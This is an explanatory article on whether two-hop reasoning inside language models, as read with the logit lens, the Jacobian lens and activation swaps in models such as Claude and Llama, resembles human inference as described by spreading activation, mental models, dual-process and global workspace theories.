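# Does multi-step reasoning inside neural networks resemble human inference?

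## Two-step questions, and how networks and people are thought to answer them

Multi-step reasoning uses one conclusion as the starting point for another. Someone who works out when a train leaves, and from that works out when to get up, has reasoned in two steps. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also correctly answer questions that seem to need several steps, often without writing any of the steps down. Researchers in AI and psychology have therefore tried to find out what happens inside a network between question and answer, and how closely it resembles human reasoning.

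The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". Answering this takes two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. A question like this, where the first fact supplies the subject of the second, is called a two-hop question. "Texas" is the intermediate answer, which many papers call the bridge entity, and it appears in neither the question nor the reply.

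*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) extends this example to 100 prompts on the same template, half with a US state as the middle step and half with another country. A model that just named the best-known place nearby would get many of them wrong. For example, the right answer is Sacramento for Los Angeles, Ottawa for Toronto, and New Delhi for Mumbai.

Still, a correct answer doesn't show that the model took both steps. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, illustrate this by asking for the first letter of the name of the colour of a common banana. The answer is "y", and they expect most people to say or picture "yellow" before reaching it. A network could reach the answer in at least four ways.

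- **One intermediate answer.** The network retrieves "yellow" from "banana" and then retrieves "y" from "yellow".
- **Direct lookup.** The network has stored "first letter of its colour" as an attribute of bananas in its own right, and goes from "banana" to "y" without representing any colour.
- **Word statistics.** The words "banana", "color" and "letter" tend to occur near "y" in the training text, and their combined pull produces it. No fact about bananas plays a part.
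- **A distribution of intermediate answers.** The network activates several colours together, yellow strongly and brown and green more weakly, and applies the "first letter" step to all of them at once.

Direct lookup wastes storage, which is a reason to doubt that a network could rely on it for every two-step question. With a thousand objects, fifty colours and a hundred questions about each colour, storing every combined fact takes 100,000 entries, while storing each object's colour and each colour's answers separately takes 6,000. But common combinations may appear in the training text often enough for a network to memorise them, and the Dallas question could easily be one of these.

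The distributional strategy, which is the one Shalev and colleagues propose, has a precise form. Call any word that is active as a possible intermediate or final answer, right or wrong, a candidate. Write the strengths of all the candidate colours as a list of numbers, $\vec{A1}$, and the strengths of all the candidate letters as another list, $\vec{A2}$. The proposal is that a single table of weights, the matrix $Q_2$, turns one list into the other:

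$$\vec{A2} = Q_2 \times \vec{A1}$$

The matrix $Q_2$ depends only on the second half of the question ("what is the first letter of ...?"), so it should be the same for bananas, plums and fire engines. An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from having one intermediate answer. Suppose yellow has strength 8, brown 3, black 2 and green 1. If $Q_2$ passes each colour's strength to its first letter, "y" gets 8, "b" gets 5 from brown and black combined, and "g" gets 1. If the process instead selected yellow before the second step, the other colours would contribute nothing.

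A network can use several of these strategies at once. Shalev and colleagues expect training on statistics to push a model towards a mixture that varies with the question and its wording, and Lindsey and colleagues found that a genuine two-step route to "Austin" coexists with shortcut reasoning in the same forward pass. So we should probably ask how much a given answer depends on each strategy, rather than which one the network uses, and answering that requires looking inside the network.

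### One pass through the network

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score for every token that might come next. One run of the input through all the network's layers is called a forward pass. At each token position the network keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes it as a shared memory. In the first layers this vector encodes little beyond the identity of the current token, and by the last layers it holds the prediction. Much of the research on the layers in between assumes that concepts correspond to directions in the vector's space, so that a layer can write "Texas" by adding a certain pattern of numbers, and later layers can respond to that pattern.

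Two kinds of layer add to the residual stream. Attention layers move information between token positions. In the Dallas question, for example, they can copy information that earlier layers computed at the word "Dallas" to the final word, "is". Feed-forward layers, also called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), process the information within a single position. After the last layer, the network multiplies the residual stream by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, to get one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

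Within a forward pass, information travels only upward through the layers, so layer 20 cannot use a result from layer 30. A network that answers the Dallas question in two steps must therefore produce "Texas" early enough to leave some layers for finding the capital. If the model writes "Dallas is in Texas" before it answers, this constraint loosens, because the written text becomes input to the first layer on the next pass. Intermediate reasoning that is written out is called a chain of thought.

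Training doesn't guarantee that a model's hidden process resembles human thinking, even though its written chain of thought often reads like a person thinking aloud. Shalev and colleagues point out that training rewards a model for its output and doesn't constrain the internal process that generates it. When the model writes no steps, any of the four strategies meets the training objective as long as it produces "y".

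### Reading a hidden layer, and changing it

The simplest way to look at a middle layer is to pretend that it is the last one. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway up and lists the tokens that come out with high scores. In the notation of Shalev and colleagues, the activation of a word at layer $l$ is

$$\text{activation}_l(\text{word}) = (W x^l)_t$$

where $x^l$ is the layer's output after a standard rescaling, $W$ is the unembedding matrix, and $t$ is the position in the vocabulary of the token that stands for the word. If "yellow" scores highly at layer 25 of a network that is about to output "y", then the network probably has the colour in play, since "yellow" would be no use as the next token.

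The trouble is that $W$ belongs to the top of the network. Using it lower down assumes that every layer writes its concepts in the same coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues report that this is a fair approximation in late layers and gets worse in earlier ones, where the readout can turn to gibberish. Their remedy is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Take the residual stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and nudge it slightly. The nudge travels up through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vectors at that position and at every later one. For small nudges the shift is proportional to the nudge, and the table of proportions is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts of ordinary text:

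$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

To read a hidden state, they multiply it by $J_\ell$, which translates it into the coordinates of the top layer, and only then rescale the result and apply the same unembedding matrix $W$ as before:

$$z = J_\ell h_\ell, \qquad \text{readout} = \text{softmax}(W \hat{z})$$

Here $z$ is the translated state and $\hat{z}$ is $z$ after the usual rescaling. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

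In a prompt about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, a push towards "spider" raises the score of "8". Averaging over a thousand unrelated prompts mostly removes that link, and should leave the spider direction's general tendency to make the model say "spider", either immediately or later. The lens therefore picks up concepts that the model is in a position to name, including ones it is not about to name.

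Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of hidden states that can be built by adding positive multiples of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. The part of an actual hidden state that lies in this set is its J-space component. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, derive that it is also biased towards directions in which, roughly, a small disturbance grows most and does so coherently.

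Finding "yellow" in a middle layer does not show that the network used it to answer. Bananas and yellow often appear together in text, so the network might represent the colour as a by-product and get the letter some other way. Researchers test this by intervening on the hidden state. In a swap, they replace one concept's direction with another's, let the forward pass continue, and check whether the answer changes to match.

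Gurnee and colleagues did this with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger Anthropic model, completes it with "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Imagine a hidden state with just three numbers in it: 4 along the spider direction, 0.5 along the ant direction, and 3 for everything else. The swap exchanges the first two, which gives 0.5, 4 and 3. In symbols, with $V$ holding the two J-lens vectors side by side,

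$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $c$ is the pair of strengths (4 and 0.5), $\sigma$ exchanges them, and $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, a device for measuring the two strengths separately even when the directions overlap, as they generally do in a real network. Everything outside the two directions stays as it was. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6", which is right for an ant. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier done the same kind of thing to the Dallas question with a different way of finding directions, putting California in place of Texas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

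With these tools the four strategies stop being equivalent. For the banana question they lead one to expect the following.

| Strategy | Reading of the middle layers | Effect of swapping yellow for green |
|---|---|---|
| One intermediate answer | Yellow stands out alone | The answer becomes "g" |
| Direct lookup | No colour need appear | The answer stays "y" |
| Word statistics | Colours may appear as associates of "banana", but do no work | The answer stays "y" |
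| Distribution of intermediate answers | Several colours appear, ranked like their letters in the output | "g" rises to the top; weakening brown would separately lower "b" |

Reading an intermediate answer from the network does not by itself rule out word statistics as an explanation. Swapping the leading colour cannot show whether the network holds one intermediate answer or a distribution over several. Distinguishing these requires examining the weaker candidates too, and preferably intervening on them.

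### What theories of human thought predict

Psychologists have no equivalent of a lens for reading the unspoken step in a person's head, so they infer it from response times, errors and interference between tasks. When people add three numbers, for instance, they start by adding the first two, and *Activation of the intermediate sum in intentional and automatic calculations* reports that participants afterwards have difficulty telling this sum apart from the numbers in the problem. The intermediate answer seems to stay active after it has been used. Several families of theory try to explain such cases, and each explains two-step questions differently.

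Quillian proposed spreading activation, a theory of memory, in the 1960s, and Collins and Loftus extended it in 1975. The theory treats memory as a network of linked concepts. Retrieving a concept activates it, and activation passes automatically along the links to related concepts. Any activation that remains makes those concepts easier to retrieve for a while. "Banana" therefore activates yellow, brown and green together, in proportion to the strength of the links, along with concepts irrelevant to the question, such as peel and monkey. In the Dallas question, "Dallas" and "capital" both send out activation, and Austin is activated more strongly because it receives activation from both. The theory predicts that several candidates will be active to different degrees, and that errors will be close associates, such as Houston.

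Theories of deduction try to explain how people reach the conclusions they draw. According to one group of theories, including those of Rips and of Braine and O'Brien, people have a natural logic of formal rules and reach a conclusion by applying them in sequence. *Causal reasoning with mental models*, which argues against this view, gives an example of such a rule: if A causes B, and B prevents C, then A prevents C. The equivalent for Dallas would be that if a city is in a state, and that state has a certain capital, then this is the capital of the state containing the city. Such a rule has slots for the particular terms, so it works as well for a city one has just heard of as for Dallas. Someone reasoning by rules should fill the state slot with Texas and then move on, and a question should get harder as it requires more rule applications. These theories have no obvious place for other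 states that compete with Texas as the intermediate answer.

Johnson-Laird (2010), in *Mental models and human reasoning*, takes the opposing view that people reason by envisaging possibilities, each a mental model, that are consistent with a perception, a set of assertions or a memory. The Dallas question has only one possibility to envisage, so his theory and the rule theories make much the same prediction. The banana question distinguishes them better, since a banana can be yellow, green when unripe or brown when old. A reasoner could in principle keep all three colours in mind, but models take up working memory (the small store for information in use), and according to *A New Look to a Classic Issue*, a study of reasoning in secondary-school pupils, people therefore think about as few alternatives as they can. The model theory thus predicts that people will think of one colour, perhaps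 two with effort, and make mistakes because they leave out other possibilities. Both the rule theories and the model theory were developed mainly to explain reasoning from explicit premises, so a trivia question answered from memory is slightly outside their usual scope.

Dual-process theory divides thinking into Type 1 processes, which run automatically once triggered, and Type 2 processes, which need working memory and let a person think through a hypothetical situation without confusing it with the real one. In the usual version, Type 1 supplies a default answer and Type 2 sometimes overrides it. "Austin" may come to mind immediately if the question is familiar, but otherwise the person has to work through the middle step. A second task that fills working memory should make that step harder.

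In Evans and Stanovich's scheme, as *Using quantitative trait in adults with ADHD to test predictions* sets it out, Type 1 processes are defined by running autonomously and without working memory. Speed and lack of awareness tend to accompany them but don't define them, so a forward pass doesn't count as Type 1 just because it is quick and silent. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (2025) describes studies in which people gave logically correct answers under time pressure or with their working memory constrained, which challenges the traditional claim that only Type 2 processes have access to logical rules. A fast correct answer to a two-step question is therefore poor evidence about which type of process produced it, in a person or in a network.

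Global workspace theory, which began with the psychologist Bernard Baars, concerns how separate processes in the brain share information. Many specialised processors work in parallel and without awareness, and a content becomes conscious when it enters a common workspace that makes it available to all of them. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* (2023) stresses that this workspace holds only a few items at a time, so conscious contents follow one another in sequence. On this theory, the process that locates cities would have to put "Texas" into the workspace before the process that recalls capitals could use it, at least when the combination is new to the person.

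That makes the middle step a bottleneck. *The Brain's Router* (2010) estimates that chaining mental operations takes 100 to 500 milliseconds per step. The theory also implies that chaining should fail when a person is not conscious of the material, and there is direct evidence for this. Sackur and Dehaene asked people to add two to a digit, or subtract two from it, and then compare the result with five. In *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (2009), they report that either operation could proceed on a digit that participants did not consciously perceive, but that the two operations did not chain. The content is very different from a question about state capitals, but the task has the same structure as a two-hop question, with the result of the addition or subtraction as the intermediate answer.

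### Three levels at which two systems can be alike

Whether a network reasons like a person depends on what kind of resemblance is meant. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that one can study an information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same division to language models, where the machinery consists of the network's weights and units. Adapting this division to compare networks with people gives these levels of resemblance.

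At the **behavioural level**, two systems are alike if they give the same answers and make the same errors. If people and models made errors on the same questions and in the same direction, that would be stronger evidence of similarity than shared correct answers, because everybody who knows the facts says "Austin", however they reach it. This level is somewhat narrower than Marr's top level, which also includes the purpose of a computation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a proposal for assessing consciousness in AI, likewise treats the mapping from inputs to outputs as the counterpart of Marr's top level.

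At the **algorithmic level**, two systems are alike if they go through the same steps with the same kind of representations. The order of the steps matters, and so does whether the system holds one candidate or several between steps. All four banana strategies produce "y", so they match at the behavioural level but differ at the algorithmic level.

At the **physical level**, two systems are alike if the same kind of physical process carries out their steps. A laptop and a person with index cards can sort a list by the same method through very different physical processes. *From cacophony to hierarchy* divides this level into internal causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and its coupling to an environment. These distinctions matter for consciousness, but much less for two-step questions about capitals and fruit.

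Agreement at one level does not imply agreement at the level below. The lenses and swaps give evidence about the algorithmic level in networks, and response times and interference give more indirect evidence about it in people. Spreading activation, mental rules, mental models and dual-process theory are also mainly claims about that level. The neuronal version of global workspace theory also covers the level below, specifying long-range connections between brain regions and a self-sustaining burst of activity that *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (2009) calls ignition. A transformer, the type of network that underlies today's language models, has no loops within a forward pass that could sustain such a burst. Gurnee and colleagues therefore claim that the J-space performs many of the functions of a workspace, and they leave most of the brain's machinery out of the comparison.

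## Evidence that a network holds several intermediate answers at once

Shalev and colleagues' evidence for the distributional strategy comes mostly from questions about celebrities. A typical question asks for the currency of the country where a named person was born, so the intermediate answer is a country and the final answer is a currency. The researchers took 6,547 such questions, of 14 types, from Compositional Celebrities, a dataset built by Press and colleagues. Every type asks for an attribute of the birthplace, such as its capital, telephone calling code or name in Russian, and the intermediate answers include 117 countries. The researchers ended each prompt with a phrase like "The currency name is" so that the answer would naturally come next. When the name of a country or currency takes several tokens, the first token generally represents it.

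The four models given the questions were Llama-2 in two sizes, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. All are open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, small and old by current standards.

### Predicting the currency from the countries

Shalev and colleagues used the logit lens at every layer to read the activations of all 117 countries, which gives the list $\vec{A1}$. They took the logits of the possible final answers, $\vec{A2}$, from the last layer. They then used linear regression, separately for each question type, to find the matrix $Q_2$ that best predicts $\vec{A2}$ from $\vec{A1}$. They fitted the regression on four-fifths of the prompts and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth they held out. They measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation in a final answer's logit that the regression accounts for. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the regression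 does no better than always predicting the average.

The mean $R^2$ was above 0.5 from about two-thirds of the way up the network, but $R^2$ varied widely between types of question. The table gives five of the 14 types at two-thirds depth, with the results for invented people in brackets.

| Model | Calling code | Currency name | Capital | Name in Urdu | Name in Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
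| Llama-2-13B | 0.86 (0.61) | 0.75 (0.47) | 0.59 (0.48) | 0.46 (0.14) | 0.22 (0.22) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.76 (0.47) | 0.69 (0.45) | 0.39 (0.19) | 0.49 (0.07) | 0.32 (0.33) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 (0.68) | 0.72 (0.44) | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.62 (0.41) | 0.46 (0.50) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.56 (0.40) | 0.69 (0.46) | 0.59 (0.26) | 0.36 (0.06) | 0.26 (0.26) |

For the five question types that ask for the country's name in another language, 17 of 20 results fall below 0.5. The first token of a foreign name may be only a letter or two, so it may be a poor stand-in for the whole name.

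The readings also shift from intermediate to final answers in the later layers. After the middle layers, several countries first become more active, sometimes so much that the logit lens would give a country as the next word, where it would make no sense. The countries then become less active as the final answers become more active. For the banana question in Llama-2-13B, letters replace colours at around layer 30 of 40. The feed-forward layers cause most of this shift, and they seem to do so at the last token of the prompt. When Shalev and colleagues set the hidden vectors at all the other positions to zero, the damage to the answer shrank sharply after layer 15 and was minimal from layer 25 onwards, because the last position already held the necessary information by then.

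The claim that a network holds several candidates at once depends mainly on a comparison of rank orders. For each prompt, the researchers sorted the countries by activation and paired each one with the last-layer logit of its own correct answer, so a list of UK, France and Japan would be paired with the logits of pound, euro and yen. They averaged both lists over the prompts, kept the ten highest ranks, and computed the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly and −1 when one reverses the other. Two-thirds of the way through the network, the correlation is at least 0.90 in 33 of the 56 combinations of model and question type, and negative in seven. For capitals, it is between 0.92 and 1.00 in the three older models but −0.10 in Llama-3-8B. For countries' numeric codes, it is −0.96 in Llama-2-7B.

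Two further tests went beyond facts the models had learned. In the first, the researchers made up 100 names and asked all 14 questions about each. They fitted the regression on the real celebrities and applied it unchanged to the invented names, where the mean $R^2$ was still above 0.3. In the second, they asked about invented attributes of real celebrities, such as the colour of their favourite fruit or the first letter of their favourite vegetable. They fitted new regressions for these attributes, and the $R^2$ values ranged from 0.27 to 0.56.

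A model can't have memorised the currency of an invented person's birthplace, so these results are evidence against direct lookup as the whole explanation. They are weaker evidence against word statistics, because the surnames in invented names such as Luna Patel and Harper Garcia can be associated with a country and, independently, with a currency.

### Whether one list produces the other

Shalev and colleagues say that their analyses don't show direct causality. They argue that "yellow" and "y" are unlikely to be independently associated with "banana" when the ranking of the colors (yellow, brown, green) matches the ranking of their first letters ("y", "b", "g"). The matching order makes coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a common cause.

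To see why, call the hidden state at layer 25 $h$. The country activations are readings of it, $\vec{A1} = W_1 h$, where $W_1$ holds the rows of the unembedding matrix that belong to the countries. Suppose, for simplicity, that the remaining layers also act linearly, so that the final answers are $\vec{A2} = W_2 M h$, where $M$ stands for everything those layers do. If the 117 readings are detailed enough to reconstruct the variation in $h$, there is a matrix $R$ that recovers $h$ from $\vec{A1}$, and then

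$$\vec{A2} = W_2 M R \, \vec{A1}$$

The regression will recover this product with a good fit, but the derivation does not require the later layers to use the country directions. They could use another part of $h$, such as one that encodes "has a Spanish-sounding name", while the country scores reflect the same information without influencing anything.

*Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination* (Peng, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where a linear map links two sets of scores although one did not produce the other. Peng and colleagues gave Llama-3 models pairs of separate prompts, such as "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of", with thousands of different words in place of X. A linear map fitted on half of the pairs predicted the country logits from the city logits on the other half, with high correlations. The two sets come from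 different forward passes, so the city logits cannot have caused the country logits. The map also contained false links, such as a much larger weight from Indianapolis to India than to the USA. Peng and colleagues trace the regularity largely to the way models represent vocabulary, because a much simpler network with the same word representations learned similar relations. A good linear fit is therefore weak evidence of a causal step. This doesn't show that the countries play no causal role in Shalev and colleagues' models, and a model given the country prompt might itself compute a city along the way.

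Even a network that commits to one country per prompt would get a high $R^2$, because $R^2$ measures variation across prompts. Such a network would activate "UK" and then "pound" for prompts about British people, and "Japan" and then "yen" for prompts about Japanese people. A regression over all the prompts would pick up both pairings, although no single forward pass represented two countries.

The rank orders address this better because they include the lower-ranked answers as well as the top one. However, the correlations use only ten points, each averaged over the roughly 470 prompts of a question type. Averaging can turn a weak tendency into a nearly perfect order, so a Spearman correlation of 0.99 doesn't mean that the orders match within a typical prompt.

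Shalev and colleagues report further evidence for the intermediate answers. On average, the country readings from the middle layers predicted the final answers better than readings of the final answers from those same layers. One would expect this if the network computed the countries first and used them to produce the final answers. One would also partly expect it from having more readings, because 117 countries can carry more information about $h$ than, say, the nine possible first digits of a calling code.

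### Adding probabilities and adding logits

Suppose a model is unsure where someone was born, and that its country scores correspond to probabilities of 0.40 for the UK, 0.35 for France and 0.25 for Spain. If it commits to its best guess before working out the currency, it answers "pound". If it carries all three countries forward, the euro gets 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 and the pound gets 0.40, so it answers "euro", although neither of the euro countries was its first choice. In symbols, the second method is

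$$P(\text{currency}) = \sum_{\text{country}} P(\text{currency} \mid \text{country}) \, P(\text{country})$$

The equation $\vec{A2} = Q_2 \times \vec{A1}$ adds logits, although it looks like the same sum. Softmax makes a token's probability proportional to $e^a$, where $a$ is its logit, so adding two logits amounts to multiplying two probabilities.

In the example, one can take the natural logarithms of the probabilities as the logits, which gives −0.92 for the UK, −1.05 for France and −1.39 for Spain. If $Q_2$ adds the French and Spanish logits to score the euro, the euro gets −2.44 and the pound −0.92. After softmax, the euro's probability is only 0.18. Now add 5 to each country's logit, which leaves the countries' probabilities exactly as they were. The euro's logit rises to 7.56 and the pound's to 4.08, and the euro's probability jumps to 0.97. Halving the weights on France and Spain removes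 this dependence on an arbitrary constant, but then the euro gets 0.43 and the pound wins. The rule that always gives 0.60 is

$$a(\text{euro}) = \ln\left(e^{a(\text{France})} + e^{a(\text{Spain})}\right)$$

and this is not linear.

A regression fits its own weights, and over the range of logits in a dataset it may come close to this rule. A high $R^2$ is therefore equally compatible with a network that averages over its uncertainty about countries and with one that would answer "pound" here. Shalev and colleagues claim only that the relation is linear in logits. One could start to examine from behaviour alone whether the models weigh up birthplaces as a good statistician would, by looking for people whose birthplace the model gives as the UK when asked directly, but whose birthplace's currency it gives as the euro. Such pairs would suggest that it does, though the two prompts might also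 lead the model to different guesses about the country.

### One uncertain guess or several computations

Shalev and colleagues say their findings imply "parallel reasoning paths". This could mean that the network works through the UK, France and Spain side by side or, much more modestly, that it has a single uncertain guess and passes the whole guess on. The equation fits both descriptions because multiplying a matrix by a sum gives the same result as multiplying it by each part and adding the results. For example, 7 × 6 equals 5 × 6 plus 2 × 6, but a calculator that returns 42 hasn't necessarily done two multiplications.

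The difference would show in what information remains after the second step. Someone who had worked out three separate cases would know that the UK leads to the pound, France to the euro and Spain to the euro, and could revise the total on learning that the person wasn't French. The list of currency scores gives the euro a single combined score and doesn't record what each country contributed. The hidden state might keep that information elsewhere, but the regression gives no evidence about it. On the modest reading, the process is closer to the spreading activation that Shalev and colleagues offer as an analogy than to a search through alternatives. A similar dispute exists over models that reason in hidden vectors across several passes, where *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) contrasts early commitment to one answer with sustained competition among several.

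A network can hold several intermediate answers at once for different reasons, depending on the question. A person has only one birthplace, so activity spread over three countries represents uncertainty. Bananas can be yellow, green or brown, so a network with all three colors active may be representing several correct answers.

### Rival candidates in Claude models

In more recent studies of larger models, researchers have sometimes intervened on a candidate answer as well as reading it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. A feature is a unit in a more interpretable network that the researchers trained to imitate part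 of the model. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at that point changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit".

The researchers also inserted a planned word, either "rabbit" or "green", into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. In the carrot couplet, steering worked only at the line break. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to plan similarly. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, swapping a planned "fight" for "light" changed the word before the rhyme from "coming" to "morning".

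A medical example from Lindsey and colleagues is closer to a case of several intermediate answers than the rhyme words are, since those are options for something the model has yet to write. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances, which are a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The diagnosis is the intermediate answer and the symptom is the final one. Features for pre-eclampsia were active, although the word was not in the prompt, and features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders were active at the same time. When the researchers inhibited the pre-eclampsia features, the model's top suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile-duct disorder.

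This result is probably the best available evidence that a network can hold two intermediate answers and proceed from either. It shows that the second diagnosis was active from the start and could take over, but not that it affected the original answer, which the distributional strategy requires. Showing that would require inhibiting the weaker diagnosis and leaving the stronger one alone. The result is also a single case, from a method that the researchers say gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They found planned rhyme words in only about half the poems they examined.

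Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, the J-lens showed "forty" in the middle layers, along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". These look more like one imprecise estimate than rival hypotheses, as when a person judges the length of a line by eye to be "about forty". In another passage, they asked for the length of a line directly, and the model answered 46. When they swapped all the numbers in the forties for the corresponding numbers in the sixties, the answer became 65. When they asked for the number's first letter instead, the same swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The number representations therefore feed a second step, but because the swap changed nearby numbers together, it doesn't show whether 39 and 41 contribute anything when "forty" is strongest. The researchers observe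 some competition for places in the J-space, but leave open whether selection there is as all-or-none as it is thought to be in the brain.

### Questions with several correct answers

A network can hold several intermediate answers at once only if it can retrieve several answers together. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) examine this ability by asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct questions with many right answers, where the model must name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist, or three films with a given actor. They kept only the cases where all three answers were correct, which ranged from about 10% of the songs questions for Mistral to 73% of the cities questions for Llama.

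A model could list three cities in a country in two ways. It could retrieve one new city at a time, using different attention heads for each, or it could retrieve all the cities every time and suppress those it has already given. To find out which, Yan and Jia applied the unembedding matrix to what each attention layer and each feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream at the last token. In the middle layers, attention mainly brings in the subject, such as the country. From the middle layers to the later ones, the feed-forward layers raise the logits of all three answers together, whichever one is due next. From layer 28, the logits of answers already given fall. Attention identifies these answers in the earlier text, and the feed-forward layers strengthen the suppression.

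They backed up these readings with causal tracing, which adds noise to some input tokens and then restores the original activations of one component at a time. When the noise was on the subject, restoring a component raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of about 0.55 at the peak. The peaks were similar in size when the noise was on the earlier answers. So both the subject and the earlier answers affect the model's next output. The country regressions lack a causal test of this kind.

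The result shows that several answers can be active in one forward pass, and that the network doesn't need a separate retrieval for each. But it is limited as evidence about two-hop questions. Yan and Jia tracked only the three answers that the model went on to give, so "all answers" means those three, not every city in the country. Their questions also have only one hop, so Los Angeles and Seattle are final answers that no second step has to use.

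### Intervening on the runner-up

The evidence is much better for the leading intermediate answer than for the others. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the intermediate answer in 50 two-hop questions with a random alternative of the same kind. The final answer that matched the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

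Some of the failures may have occurred because part of the original concept stayed in place, so they should not all be attributed to a hidden distribution of rival answers. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), which applied similar interventions to models that take images as well as text, supports this explanation. In 40 multi-hop questions that began from a picture of a national flag, intervening on the country could redirect the final answer. The interventions worked better when they included more word forms of the country's name, and better still when they used a broader selection of J-lens components. A concept may thus occupy several directions at once, and several active tokens may sometimes be different forms of one candidate answer.

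In another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the J-lens showed "Spanish" while the model read a Spanish passage, whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when they asked it to name the passage's language, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Runner-up countries could likewise appear in the J-lens without affecting the model's answer.

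Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, propose an account similar to that of Shalev and colleagues. They suggest that early feed-forward layers recall many related facts with varying probability, and later attention layers extract the answer from the accumulated facts. They tested this on GPT-J-6B and Llama-3-8B with questions of up to four hops. But their readings tracked the entities on the correct chain, and their interventions corrupted a whole activation at a given token and layer, so they didn't isolate the effect of a wrong but plausible intermediate answer.

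None of these studies repeats the 2024 regressions on newer models or tests whether the relationships they found are causal, and no such causal test seems to have been published. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) already isolates single steps by replacing a hidden state with one from a question that differs only in the entity at one hop. A similar test of competing intermediate answers could use currency questions for which the model ranks the UK first, followed by France and Spain. It would weaken only France in the hidden state, with an equally large change in an unrelated direction as a control. If the later layers use the whole distribution, the euro's logit should fall. If they use only the leading country, or if the country scores are by-products of something else, the logit should hardly move. A second test would replace France with Japan, which should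 lower the euro's logit and raise the yen's.

If the model averages over countries, removing France in the worked example should change its answer from "euro" to "pound", even though France was never its best guess. The removal leaves the UK at 0.40 and Spain at 0.25, which become 0.62 and 0.38 when rescaled to add up to 1.

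## Whether people keep several possibilities or settle on one

In the early 1970s, psychologists were already asking whether people carry uncertainty from one step of reasoning into the next. Some of this work was for military intelligence, where a conclusion drawn from one report becomes evidence for a further conclusion. Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, describe an analyst who uses a message to judge the posture of an enemy's striking force, uses the posture to judge a set of indicators, and uses those to judge whether the enemy will attack, defend or withdraw. They write the ideal calculation as a chain of tables:

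$$V_{D,H} = M_{A,H} \times M_{B,A} \times V_{D,B}$$

Here $V_{D,B}$ lists the probability of the message $D$ under each posture, and $V_{D,H}$ lists its probability under each course of action. The two $M$ tables hold the probabilities that link one stage to the next, and no stage selects a single possibility. The equation has the same form as Shalev and colleagues', except that its numbers are probabilities, so adding them is legitimate.

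A person might take a shortcut and treat the most likely result of the first stage as certain. Suppose an analyst is 70% sure that the enemy is massing troops, and the probability of an attack is 0.8 if it is and 0.2 if it isn't. The full calculation gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The shortcut gives 0.8, which is overconfident, and the overconfidence can grow with each further stage. The shortcut's name, "best guess", comes from *Best-guess errors in multistage inference* (Steiger and Gettys, 1972) and *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973). Johnson and Halpin's remedy was to let people judge the individual links and have a computer combine those judgments. In a trial with 50 messages, intelligence officers who had this help identified the enemy's actual plan earlier than officers without it. However, the officers also received ready-made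 estimates for the intermediate stages, and Johnson and Halpin warn that this may have biased the comparison.

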